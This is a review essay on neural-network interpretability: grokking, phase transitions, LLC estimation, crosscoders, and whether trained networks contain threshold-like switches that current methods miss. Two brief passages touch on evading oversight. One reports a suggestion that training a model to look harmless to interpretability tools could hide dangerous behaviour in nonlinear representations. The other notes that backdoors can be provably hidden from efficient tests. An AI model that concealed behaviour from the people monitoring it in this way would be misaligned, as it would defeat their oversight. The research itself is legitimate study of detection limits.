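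Each term in the logit equals 1 at the right answer. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, nearly the same as the right one. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong one about 2.6.

Little of the network's computation looks threshold-like. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the feed-forward layer's 512 ReLU neurons with quadratic functions of sines and cosines, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

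They then used the five key frequencies to measure two losses at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its logits, so it shows how well the new algorithm works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed. This removal should disrupt answers from the new algorithm but not memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies.

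| Phase | Passes through the training data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Level | Drops suddenly |

Test accuracy jumped only after the circuit had formed, while weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, was removing the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't predict when the jump will happen.

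The idea of a progress measure came from Barak and colleagues' 2022 work on parities. In a parity task, the label depends on whether an odd number of certain bits in a long string are 1. If the string is random, any incomplete set of those bits carries no information about the label, so accuracy can stay at chance until the network combines them all. According to Nanda and colleagues, Barak and colleagues proved that training amplifies a particular mechanism and defined a progress measure heuristically. They based the measure on a theory of training, not on a finished circuit.

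### What later work confirmed and corrected

Later work has mostly supported the Fourier algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same kind of periodic features in a model that generates images. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the architecture or training settings changes the circuit, but argues that the variants share one abstract algorithm.

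*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The researchers studied simple ReLU networks without attention, extracted the phases of the waves (how far each is shifted), and built idealised networks from them. Some of the original networks had failed to generalise because many of their training labels were wrong. Those networks had an accuracy of 0.40%, but the idealised networks built from their phases reached 95.8%. The paper's conclusion may be too strong, because the researchers supplied the idealised form themselves, much as a probe can supply a threshold.

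The input weights of these ReLU networks also formed near-binary square waves instead of smooth ones, so a neuron's weight flips between two values as the input number increases. If each number has its own input weight, as is usual in this task, these flips are differences between entries in a lookup table rather than a switch. Moving gradually from the input for 6 to the input for 7 would change the neuron's pre-activation linearly.

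Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the physicists' test in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They used the modulus p as the system size and varied the share of all pairs used for training. At the end of training, they measured how strongly the variation in hidden activations was concentrated in its five largest directions. Their main sweep covered 13 primes and 10 training shares, with 50 random seeds for each combination, and a follow-up went up to p = 397.

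The transition became steeper as p grew. One statistic's curves should cross at the same point for all sizes, and they did so when about 39% of the data was used for training in the main sweep and about 42% in the follow-up. A power law in p fitted the largest variance between seeds better than a curve that levels off, as expected for a true transition.

This is better evidence than one steep curve, but it has limits. The levelling-off curve, 1 − e^(−bp), grows at most in proportion to p. If the variance grew faster than that over the tested range, the power law would fit better even if the growth stopped at larger sizes. Bi and colleagues note that they tested only one simple alternative. More importantly, they found a threshold in the amount of data, which doesn't establish that the late jump within a single training run is a phase transition. They also couldn't tell whether the change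 at the threshold is a jump or a continuous transition. One statistic pointed to a jump at the largest sizes, but the seeds didn't split into two groups.

### The problem of hindsight

Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss only after they knew the five key frequencies. Barez and colleagues say that other researchers also usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

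Measuring progress by similarity to the final network can make it look smooth even when the weights are moving in no particular direction. Suppose the weights move at random for T steps in a space with many dimensions. The overlap between their position after t steps and their final position is about t/T of its final value, because the later steps are unrelated to the earlier ones. The measured similarity would therefore rise in a straight line.

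Restricted loss is much more meaningful than similarity, because it tests whether part of the network gives the right answers. But there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 possible frequencies, so someone watching the run wouldn't have known which loss to plot. The right measure also depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the concentration of the weights in a few frequencies tracks grokking on modular addition, but that a better measure for multiplication is how strongly the waves are biased towards sines or cosines.

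Researchers might be able to choose the progress measure in advance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, and that their initial size and phase alignment determine which one dominates. If so, researchers could name the likely key frequencies before training and then check whether the corresponding restricted loss falls. Running the same measure on networks that never generalise would be a useful control. Progress measures currently explain the mechanism of grokking well, but researchers need the finished network to identify that mechanism.

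### The dispute over emergent abilities

Sudden changes have also been reported as models grow. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that appear abruptly at a certain scale. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these apparent jumps result from how answers are scored. For example, if a ten-token answer is accepted only when every token is right, and errors are independent, the score is the per-token accuracy to the tenth power.

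| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

If token errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 raises exact match on a ten-token answer by 0.09, then 0.15, then 0.25. The increases grow because the scorer marks an answer correct only when all ten tokens are correct. Longer answers make the effect stronger. With 100 tokens, going from 0.95 to 0.99 per token raises exact match from 0.006 to 0.37.

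This explains many jumps but not all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out that even Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent. As a different explanation, they propose that training runs with different random seeds fall into two groups.

Researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of runs failed and another did well. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model per size could see a jump. If the success rate went from 40% to 60%, for instance, the average would rise modestly while the most common outcome changed from failure to success.

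Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so exact-match scoring didn't cause the split. The split appeared abruptly, at three layers when they varied depth and at two heads per layer when they varied width, but a majority of runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Models therefore had to reach a threshold size to learn the task at all, and beyond it their chance of learning the task rose gradually.

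Researchers found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer in 80 random ways, then continued training each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near zero because they didn't produce answers in the right format. At 10%, the versions split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Their loss on the questions also split into two groups, but their ordinary training loss did not. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, all versions scored around 25% or higher. The 80 versions shared most of their pretrained weights, so they are an imperfect substitute for 80 models trained from scratch.

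In a grammar task, models had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a simpler one based on word order. On examples that separate the rules, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, because the two groups had learned different rules. Three-layer models clustered around 70%.

The mirage argument therefore can't explain every jump. But two groups of runs show only that training can end in different solutions, and either solution could use a graded mechanism inside the network. Zhao and colleagues' approach also requires a task chosen in advance, and it locates a change in scale or data without identifying the mechanism. A natural next step would be to compare the circuits of a successful and a failed run of the same size.

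A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) introduces POLCA, a method that splits each example's loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space, then groups examples whose contributions change together. Without anyone specifying skills beforehand, POLCA found groups with sudden improvements even though the overall loss was smooth. In one such group, the model has to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. However, if one contribution drops suddenly while a group's total loss stays smooth, the other contributions must rise to compensate. Some of these breakthroughs may therefore be changes in how the network does something it could already do. POLCA identifies when a change happens and which examples it affects, but researchers would still have to find the circuit involved.

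### Induction heads and the local learning coefficient

Another well-known transition is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. Suppose a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again. At "Smith", a previous-token head in an early layer records that the preceding token was "Mary". At the second "Mary", an induction head in a later layer attends to "Smith" and raises the score of "Smith" as the next token. This circuit lets the model use repetition in its context, which is a simple form of in-context learning.

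Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such transitions without first specifying a circuit. They used the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well as the current one. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, as ε shrinks,

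V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. A network with a single weight w shows what this means. If the loss is w², the interval of acceptable weights shrinks 100-fold when ε shrinks 10,000-fold, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval shrinks only 10-fold, so λ = 1/4. A low LLC therefore means that the weights can vary in many ways without much effect on the loss, and researchers often read it as a sign of a simpler solution.

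Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network. Researchers instead estimate the LLC, usually with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). They start from the trained weights and take many small gradient steps with random noise, adding a force that pulls the weights back toward the starting point. They then multiply the average rise in loss by a constant. If the average rise is small, there are many good settings nearby, so the LLC is low.

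Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers. They estimated the LLC throughout training and used plateaus in its curve to divide training into five stages.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or more tokens and uses position |
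| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | After 17,000 | None identified |

As in grokking, the mechanism began to form before its effects were visible. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions in stage 2, before the outputs or attention patterns measurably changed.

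The LLC gave the dates without using any information about induction heads, but it didn't identify the heads. Hoogland and colleagues found them with separate scores designed for a circuit that Olsson and colleagues had already described. The LLC also marked stage 5, but nobody knew what to look for there, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists that stage's main change as undetermined. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce a separate stage, so the LLC could easily miss a small new switch.

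The LLC can also track grokking. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition, with a squaring activation instead of ReLU. Averaged over 100 seeds, the LLC estimated from the training examples alone rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples improved. A simpler measure of the loss's average curvature followed the LLC closely until the end of grokking, so the LLC was not needed to date this transition.

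Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as a move from a complex memorised solution to a simpler general one. Their formulas alone don't establish this. For the network in their main plot (modulus 53, 1,024 hidden neurons), the formulas give an LLC of at most 27,136 for a memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical general one. The comparison isn't fair, because the lower figure treats the first layer's weights as frozen. The general solution could also have a lower LLC if it used far fewer distinct neurons. For now, the evidence for the fall comes from the measurements.

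### Problems with estimating the LLC

Those measurements depend on SGLD, a sampling procedure without firm guarantees. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the usual proofs that SGLD works assume limits on how fast the gradient grows. Even deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, violate these assumptions.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five sampling methods on deep linear networks, whose true LLC is known. Plain SGLD came close to the true value only at step sizes where a significant share of its runs failed. Its estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, where the true LLC is lowest. This bias could exaggerate a real fall in the LLC during training. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight, worked over a wider range of settings and ranked networks by LLC more reliably.

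They also estimated the LLC of attention heads in a language model, where the true value is unknown. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly, but plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning.

The sampler's settings don't carry over well between experiments. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, a 300-fold range, to keep its estimates stable. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) searched for one setting that worked at all the selected checkpoints, and leaves the robustness of this choice to future work. In addition, the theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, but researchers estimate it throughout training. A stage boundary is therefore more convincing if it stays in place when the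 sampler's settings change.

### Comparing features across checkpoints

A change in the LLC has no label, but a feature can have one. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several models or checkpoints at once. As *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes it, the crosscoder adds up an encoding from each checkpoint to get one shared set of feature activations:

f = g(Σ W_enc,m · a_m + b)

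Here a_m is checkpoint m's activation vector on a given text, W_enc,m is its encoder matrix, b is a constant vector and g is the gate. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, so a feature's direction and length can differ between checkpoints. A length near zero at one checkpoint suggests that the feature is missing there.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used this method to follow grammatical features through the pretraining of language models. One comparison used checkpoints taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. For each feature, the researchers used integrated gradients to estimate its effect on a grammatical task at each checkpoint, and compared the sizes of these effects. They labelled the ten most important features by reading the texts that activated each one most strongly.

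This method comes closer to identifying a mechanism than the LLC does, because it shows which features a task begins to rely on. But the researchers chose checkpoints around known transitions, so the method was not used to find when the transitions happened. Three checkpoints also can't show how suddenly a feature appeared, since one that is missing at 1 billion tokens and present at 4 billion could have developed gradually or abruptly in between.

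More checkpoints would help, although the training penalty can create an artificial starting date, much as it creates artificial thresholds in ordinary sparse autoencoders. Suppose a feature's true strength s grows steadily from 0 to 1 during training, while its shared activation stays at 1. The crosscoder chooses a decoder length d that minimises

(s − d)² + λd

where λ is now the size of the penalty, not the LLC. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the feature seems to be absent for the first 30% of its growth and then appears. Retraining with a different penalty is again a useful check, because a feature that really appeared suddenly would keep nearly the same date.

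## Is the gap in the tools or in the networks?

Researchers have reported a response curve with a threshold for few of the mechanisms they have traced in language models. Current methods may miss threshold-like mechanisms, or trained networks may contain few of them. Both explanations could be partly right if sharp behaviour usually comes from many components that each respond gradually.

### The case against the tools

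The argument that methods miss switches has three premises:

- Linear estimates give saturated components scores close to zero.
- Trained models contain saturated components that matter.
- Researchers use linear estimates to choose which components to examine.

If all three hold, switches are under-reported.

The evidence that linear estimates fail is strong. A straight line cannot match a saturating curve, and Kramár and colleagues found many of the resulting false negatives among attention queries and keys in trained models. AtP\* and second-order corrections recover only some of them.

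It is harder to say how common saturated components are. The dormant head in Llama 2-7B shows that saturation happens, but one head doesn't give a rate. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* offers a partial measurement for attention. It reports the spread, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores, for two Gemma models reading a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over heads was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one, and the largest spreads were 14.8 and 32.7. The share of attention that a head can give to one of n positions is at most

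e^spread / (e^spread + n − 1)

With 4,000 positions, this limit is 7% for a spread of 5.7 and 99.8% for a spread of 14.8. Late in the file, an average head therefore couldn't have put nearly all its attention on one token, though some heads could. On a 15-token prompt, about the length of an IOI prompt, the limit for a spread of 5.7 is 96%. Circuit studies, which use short prompts, may therefore find more switch-like attention than they would in long documents. Ordinary text may also understate saturation, since *SSA* (2025) attributes the collapse of attention onto a single token to large values that were rare in training.

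Not all interpretability studies screen components with linear approximations. Attribution patching, which is one such approximation, is the practical choice when a model has billions of activations to score. But *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) used exact activation patching to measure the effects of individual neurons in Llama3-8B. A survey of published methods could show how much work depends on linear screening.

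Even if all three premises hold, the size of the bias depends on how common switches are. Suppose a method finds 90% of the important graded components and 20% of the important switches. If half of the important components are switches, 18% of the components it finds will be switches. If only 5% are switches, they will make up 1.2% of the components it finds.

Researchers can also find a threshold-like mechanism without recognising it, because activation patching alone can't show that it has a threshold. Such mechanisms can therefore go unreported even without saturation or screening.

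### A device known to consist of switches

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a machine made entirely of switches. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, while it started three video games. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
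|---|---|---|
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 transistors with no effect, 1,560 that every game needed, and some that only one game needed | The transistors do general steps such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel | These transistors have no direct role in setting brightness |
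| Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict another | The registers affect the accumulator | It missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in one game |
| Factorisation into six components | The clock signal and the read-write signal | The logic that uses these signals |

Removing a transistor disables it completely and uses no gradient, so flat gradients don't explain any of these errors. The methods found important parts and some of the signals those parts carry, but didn't recover the logical operations.

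Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Circuit studies come closer to that condition because they compare prompts that differ in one respect. The experiment shows that researchers can have complete data on a machine made of switches and still not work out its logic, but it is not evidence of how many switches a language model contains.

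### Are trained networks nearly linear?

The opposing case begins with the success of linear methods. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a speculative 2023 post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, lists several examples: adding up the weights of different fine-tuned models often gives a working model, erasing a linear subspace can remove a concept, and moving along one direction inside an image generator can put sunglasses on a face. Millidge suggests that training finds linear functions more easily than strongly nonlinear ones, and that common activation functions are themselves almost linear. He guesses that networks are 90% linear in how they represent features, but admits that the figure is uncalibrated.

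The claim is about features, and Millidge agrees that the whole path from input to output is nonlinear. He pictures a nonlinear encoder that produces features, a space in which the features add up, and a nonlinear decoder that produces the output. This picture is compatible with switches, because one layer can represent x along a straight direction while the next applies the hard switch to it. The editing results are better evidence against switches, because they show that the decoder responds gradually to at least some changes.

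Millidge also raises an objection to his own view, which is that people may notice only linear structure and miss everything else. One commenter similarly suggests that researchers know linear algebra so well that they may see linear structure everywhere. Millidge adds that training a model to look harmless to interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations.

Replacing part of a network with a linear function avoids this objection, because losing an important nonlinearity should hurt the model's predictions whether or not anyone can describe what the nonlinearity does. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced each feed-forward layer, one at a time, with its best linear approximation. The table gives the rise in perplexity.

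| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, without its first layer | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

Balogh then trained a small classifier to decide, for each token, whether to use the original layer or the linear one. In GPT-2, the classifier sent 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear layer, and perplexity rose by less than 1%. The "half" in the title is therefore a loose summary and fits the Pythia models less well.

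The effects of replacing single layers also don't predict the effect of replacing many at once. Replacing any one of 12 middle layers in GPT-2 Medium with a linear approximation raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. If those increases compounded, replacing all 12 would raise perplexity by at most about 34%, but it rose by 246%. This would happen if the layers were redundant with each other, or if the linear approximations received inputs unlike the ones Balogh fitted them to.

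Balogh also argues that some nonlinear layers were harmful, because the model improved when four of them were made linear and the model was fine-tuned. The control experiment doesn't support this, since fine-tuning the ordinary model reduced perplexity by 14.8%, compared with 13.5% for the model with four linear layers. A version that mixed linear and nonlinear processing did best, with a reduction of 17.3%.

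Averaging the increase in loss over all tokens can hide rare switches. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear replacement raised cross-entropy loss by only 0.003 on the median token, but by at least 0.45 on one token in twenty, which cuts the probability of the correct token by more than a third. Removing a switch that lowers loss by 0.5 on 2% of tokens would raise perplexity by only 1%. A linear function can also match a switch perfectly on any set of tokens that all fall on one side of its threshold.

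Even so, the results are evidence against a clean division of tokens into linear and nonlinear ones. Balogh's classifiers predicted only slightly better than chance which tokens needed the original layer (AUROC 0.54 to 0.61). Sorting activations into 20 clusters at each of three layers produced no cluster whose tokens consistently needed it or consistently didn't. These results fit poorly with Balogh's claim, in a separate study, of binary routing in GPT-2 Small, although the two studies examined different models.

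Balogh also cites 2025 work by Dooms and colleagues on bilinear layers, which multiply two projections of the input and have no activation function. Language models with these layers performed competitively, so a feed-forward layer may not need thresholds of its own, though softmax attention would still provide some.

### Functions that transformers find hard to learn

Theory gives another reason to expect few switches. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies functions of n bits. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the number of single-bit flips that would change its answer, averaged over all inputs. For 25 bits, the values are as follows.

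| Function | Question it answers | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Is the number of ones even? | 25 |
| MAJORITY | Are more than half the bits ones? | 4.0 |
| FIRST | Is the first bit a one? | 1 |
| AND | Are all the bits ones? | 0.0000015 |

A transformer has trouble with PARITY because attention averages over positions. If a head attends evenly to n bits, flipping one bit changes the average by an amount proportional to 1/n. Later steps have to amplify that difference enough to change the answer. They can use large weights or a normalisation step that divides by a very small number, but both make the solution fragile. Hahn and Rofin prove that, on long enough inputs, even tiny random changes to the weights will considerably alter the output of a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function, so training would have to land on an isolated point among all possible weights.

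Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and then added small random changes to the weights. For PARITY, the change in output grew steadily with input length. For MAJORITY and FIRST, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Transformers trained on some of the inputs to a random ten-bit function generalized to the rest with a less sensitive function than the true one. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work that links lower sensitivity to greater robustness.

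This is weaker evidence against switches than it may appear, because sensitivity and sharpness are different properties. MAJORITY is a perfect switch in the number of ones, and transformers learn it well. AND is also a perfect switch, but random inputs almost never come near its threshold, so its average sensitivity is close to zero. As the number of ones rises from 0 to 25, the output of MAJORITY changes once, while the output of PARITY changes 25 times. The theory therefore predicts that transformers avoid functions that flip back and forth with many inputs, but it doesn't rule out many separate switches.

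Hahn and Rofin's bounds suggest where to look for threshold-like mechanisms. On inputs close to MAJORITY's threshold, the bounds require more amplification as the input gets longer, so the normalisation layers might respond sharply to these inputs. However, the theorems concern very long inputs and transformers without causal masking, and they describe possible solutions rather than how training proceeds.

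### Sharp attention and long inputs

*Softmax is not Enough* proves a different limit. If a head's scores stay within a fixed range, its attention to every position must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the input length n grows. Scores do stay within such a range in a transformer with a finite vocabulary and the usual kinds of layers. The paper shows the effect in a single head trained to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head focused cleanly on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as the number of items kept doubling.

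The theorem doesn't show that heads are graded on ordinary inputs, and the paper acknowledges that the heads researchers have identified look sharp on inputs like the training data. A head with a larger spread can stay sharp on longer inputs. By the formula for the largest possible share, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give half its attention to one token among about 300, while a head with a spread of 14.8 can do so among more than two million. As documents get longer, the average head would therefore lose its sharpness well before the sharpest heads do.

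The limit is also specific to softmax attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give positions exactly zero attention. When α = 2, the top position receives all the attention once its score is at least 1 higher than every other position's, however many positions there are.

### Arithmetic with many weak rules

A network can also reach a definite answer without a single switch that determines it. Nikankin and colleagues studied how four language models do arithmetic on two numbers. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later feed-forward layers were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds strongly because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons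 follow overlapping rules, and their combined effect favours 158.

If ten such neurons each add 0.5 to the correct answer's lead over one rival, the lead is 5 and the probability of the correct answer is 99.3%. Removing one neuron lowers it only to 98.9%. A search for a single deciding component would correctly find none.

The individual rules may still act as switches, since a neuron for the range 150 to 180 could turn on at one end and off at the other. The classification of neurons doesn't show whether they do. Nikankin and colleagues measured the overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most and the prompts that a rule would select. They counted an overlap above 0.6 as a match, and 91% of the top neurons matched a rule. A neuron whose activation rises and falls smoothly around 165 could pass this test as easily as one that turns on and off abruptly. Plotting each neuron's activation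 against the answer would show how abruptly it changes.

### Superposition as a reason for thresholds

Thresholds can help a network that stores more features than it has dimensions, because they filter out interference between features. Suppose a layer stores 10,000 features as random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Two of these directions typically overlap by about 0.03. When 20 features are active at strength 1, the reading for each inactive feature picks up a false signal of about 0.14. One such signal is harmless, but if the layer passed on all 10,000 readings linearly, the noise would have a total squared size of 200, compared with 20 for the real features. If the layer instead set every reading below 0.5 to zero, only about two false signals would get through.

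Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim credit the general argument to Hänni and colleagues' 2024 theory of computation in superposition. They add that a response with p = 2 can't support this kind of computation, because it can single out at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. Their finding that p is above 2 for contrastive directions fits the theory but doesn't show how steep the thresholds are.

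A commenter on Millidge's post argues that the same interference favors linear features, because nonlinear storage would let false signals do more damage. The two arguments are compatible, since a network could store features linearly and use thresholds when it reads them.

These thresholds don't have to be very sharp, since the soft switch already reduces a false signal of 0.14 to 0.0007. They also don't have to level off at the top. A ReLU with a negative bias removes weak signals and lets strong ones keep rising. With such a ReLU, attribution patching could detect the effect of turning an active feature off but not of turning an inactive one on.

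### Sharp boundaries from gentle parts

A network can have a sharp threshold even if none of its layers does. Suppose each layer nudges a quantity x towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer:

new x = x − 0.4 × sin(2πx) / (2π)

No layer moves x by more than 0.064. Each layer's slope is 1.4 at x = 0.5 and 0.6 at either end, so its response curve is close to a straight line. But the slopes multiply, so after 12 layers the slope is about 57 in the middle and 0.002 at the ends. The final output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the input moves by only 0.024, which makes the whole stack about as sharp as the hard switch.

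On a plateau, removing one layer barely changes the output (by 0.0002 at x = 0.9). Exact patching would therefore score every layer as unimportant, and a sweep of any one layer would show a gentle curve. Both results would be correct, but only a sweep across many layers would reveal the network's threshold.

Several findings fit this picture. In Janiak and colleagues' sweeps, hundreds of neurons changed state while the output usually jumped once. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers over several layers but not over single ones. Making 12 layers of GPT-2 Medium linear at once also degraded the model far more than the single-layer results would suggest. The dormant head in Llama 2-7B and the routers in mixture-of-experts models don't fit, because they switch individually.

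Linear tools and large perturbations can then both give correct results, the first about small changes and the second about large ones.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results for experiments that are already practical on small models. These experiments should all measure logits, so that the final softmax doesn't create a threshold.

| Experiment | Methods miss switches | Networks contain few switches | Gentle parts form sharp boundaries |
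|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly patch a random sample of components with low linear scores | Some have large effects | Almost none has a large effect | Almost none has a large effect alone, but groups do |
| Sweep single components over their ordinary range | Many curves are flat, steep, then flat | Most curves are nearly straight | Most curves are nearly straight |
| Sweep the whole residual stream between natural activations | Flat, steep, then flat | Nearly straight | Flat, steep, then flat |

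Janiak and colleagues' results are already evidence that the curves for the whole residual stream are not straight, so the sweep of single components would be the most informative next step. It should cover a random sample, because choosing components by their linear scores would reintroduce the bias under investigation. OR gates would complicate the patching experiment, because they also produce small effects when components are patched one at a time and large effects when they are patched together. Sweeping a whole group together can help, because a sharp gate would still produce a jump.

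### A test with graded steepness

Planted switches could measure how much each method misses. Benchmarks with known circuits, such as InterpBench, don't vary the sharpness of their mechanisms, but an experimenter could do so in an ordinary pretrained model:

1. Choose a quantity x that the model already represents along some direction, such as the sentiment of a review, and scale it so that ordinary text runs from 0 to 1.
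2. Add a component that reads x, computes sigmoid(k(x − θ)) and writes the result along a direction that changes a chosen answer. Vary the steepness k from 2 to 200, and vary the threshold θ.
3. Scale each component's output so that a full patch has the same true effect at every k.
4. Add straight-line components with the same values at both ends, as controls for methods that claim to recognise switches.
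5. Run each method on all the components, planted and natural. Record its recall, the share of planted switches that reach a shortlist of fixed size.

The experimenter should then plot recall against k and against the distance d between the clean value of x and the threshold. For attribution patching, the expected result is easy to calculate. If the clean and corrupted values lie at equal distances on either side of the threshold, then

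estimated effect / true effect = kd / sinh(kd)

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2.

| Steepness | d = 0.05 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 99% | 97% | 85% | 55% |
| k = 20 | 85% | 55% | 7% | 0.09% |
| k = 200 | 0.09% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Steepness k and distance d matter only through their product, so the recall curves for different values of k should coincide when plotted against kd. If they don't, the later layers are adding errors. Integrated gradients with m steps should work until kd roughly equals m. Activation patching should find the switch at any k, as long as the patch crosses the threshold.

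Knowing a method's recall would also help us interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose a model contains 20 switches and a method detects each one independently. With a recall of 5%, the method would miss all of them 36% of the time, so an empty result would be weak evidence that the model has no switches. With a recall of 50%, it would miss all of them in about one in a million searches.

A hand-written component may be easier to find than a learned one because it doesn't share its neurons with other features. Further training could blend it into the network, as in InterpBench, but that training would have to include intermediate values of x to preserve its steepness. The rest of the model might also learn to compensate for the new component.

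Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide behaviours in it that no efficient test will find. Recall measured on planted switches therefore applies only to similar switches, not to ones that someone has deliberately hidden.
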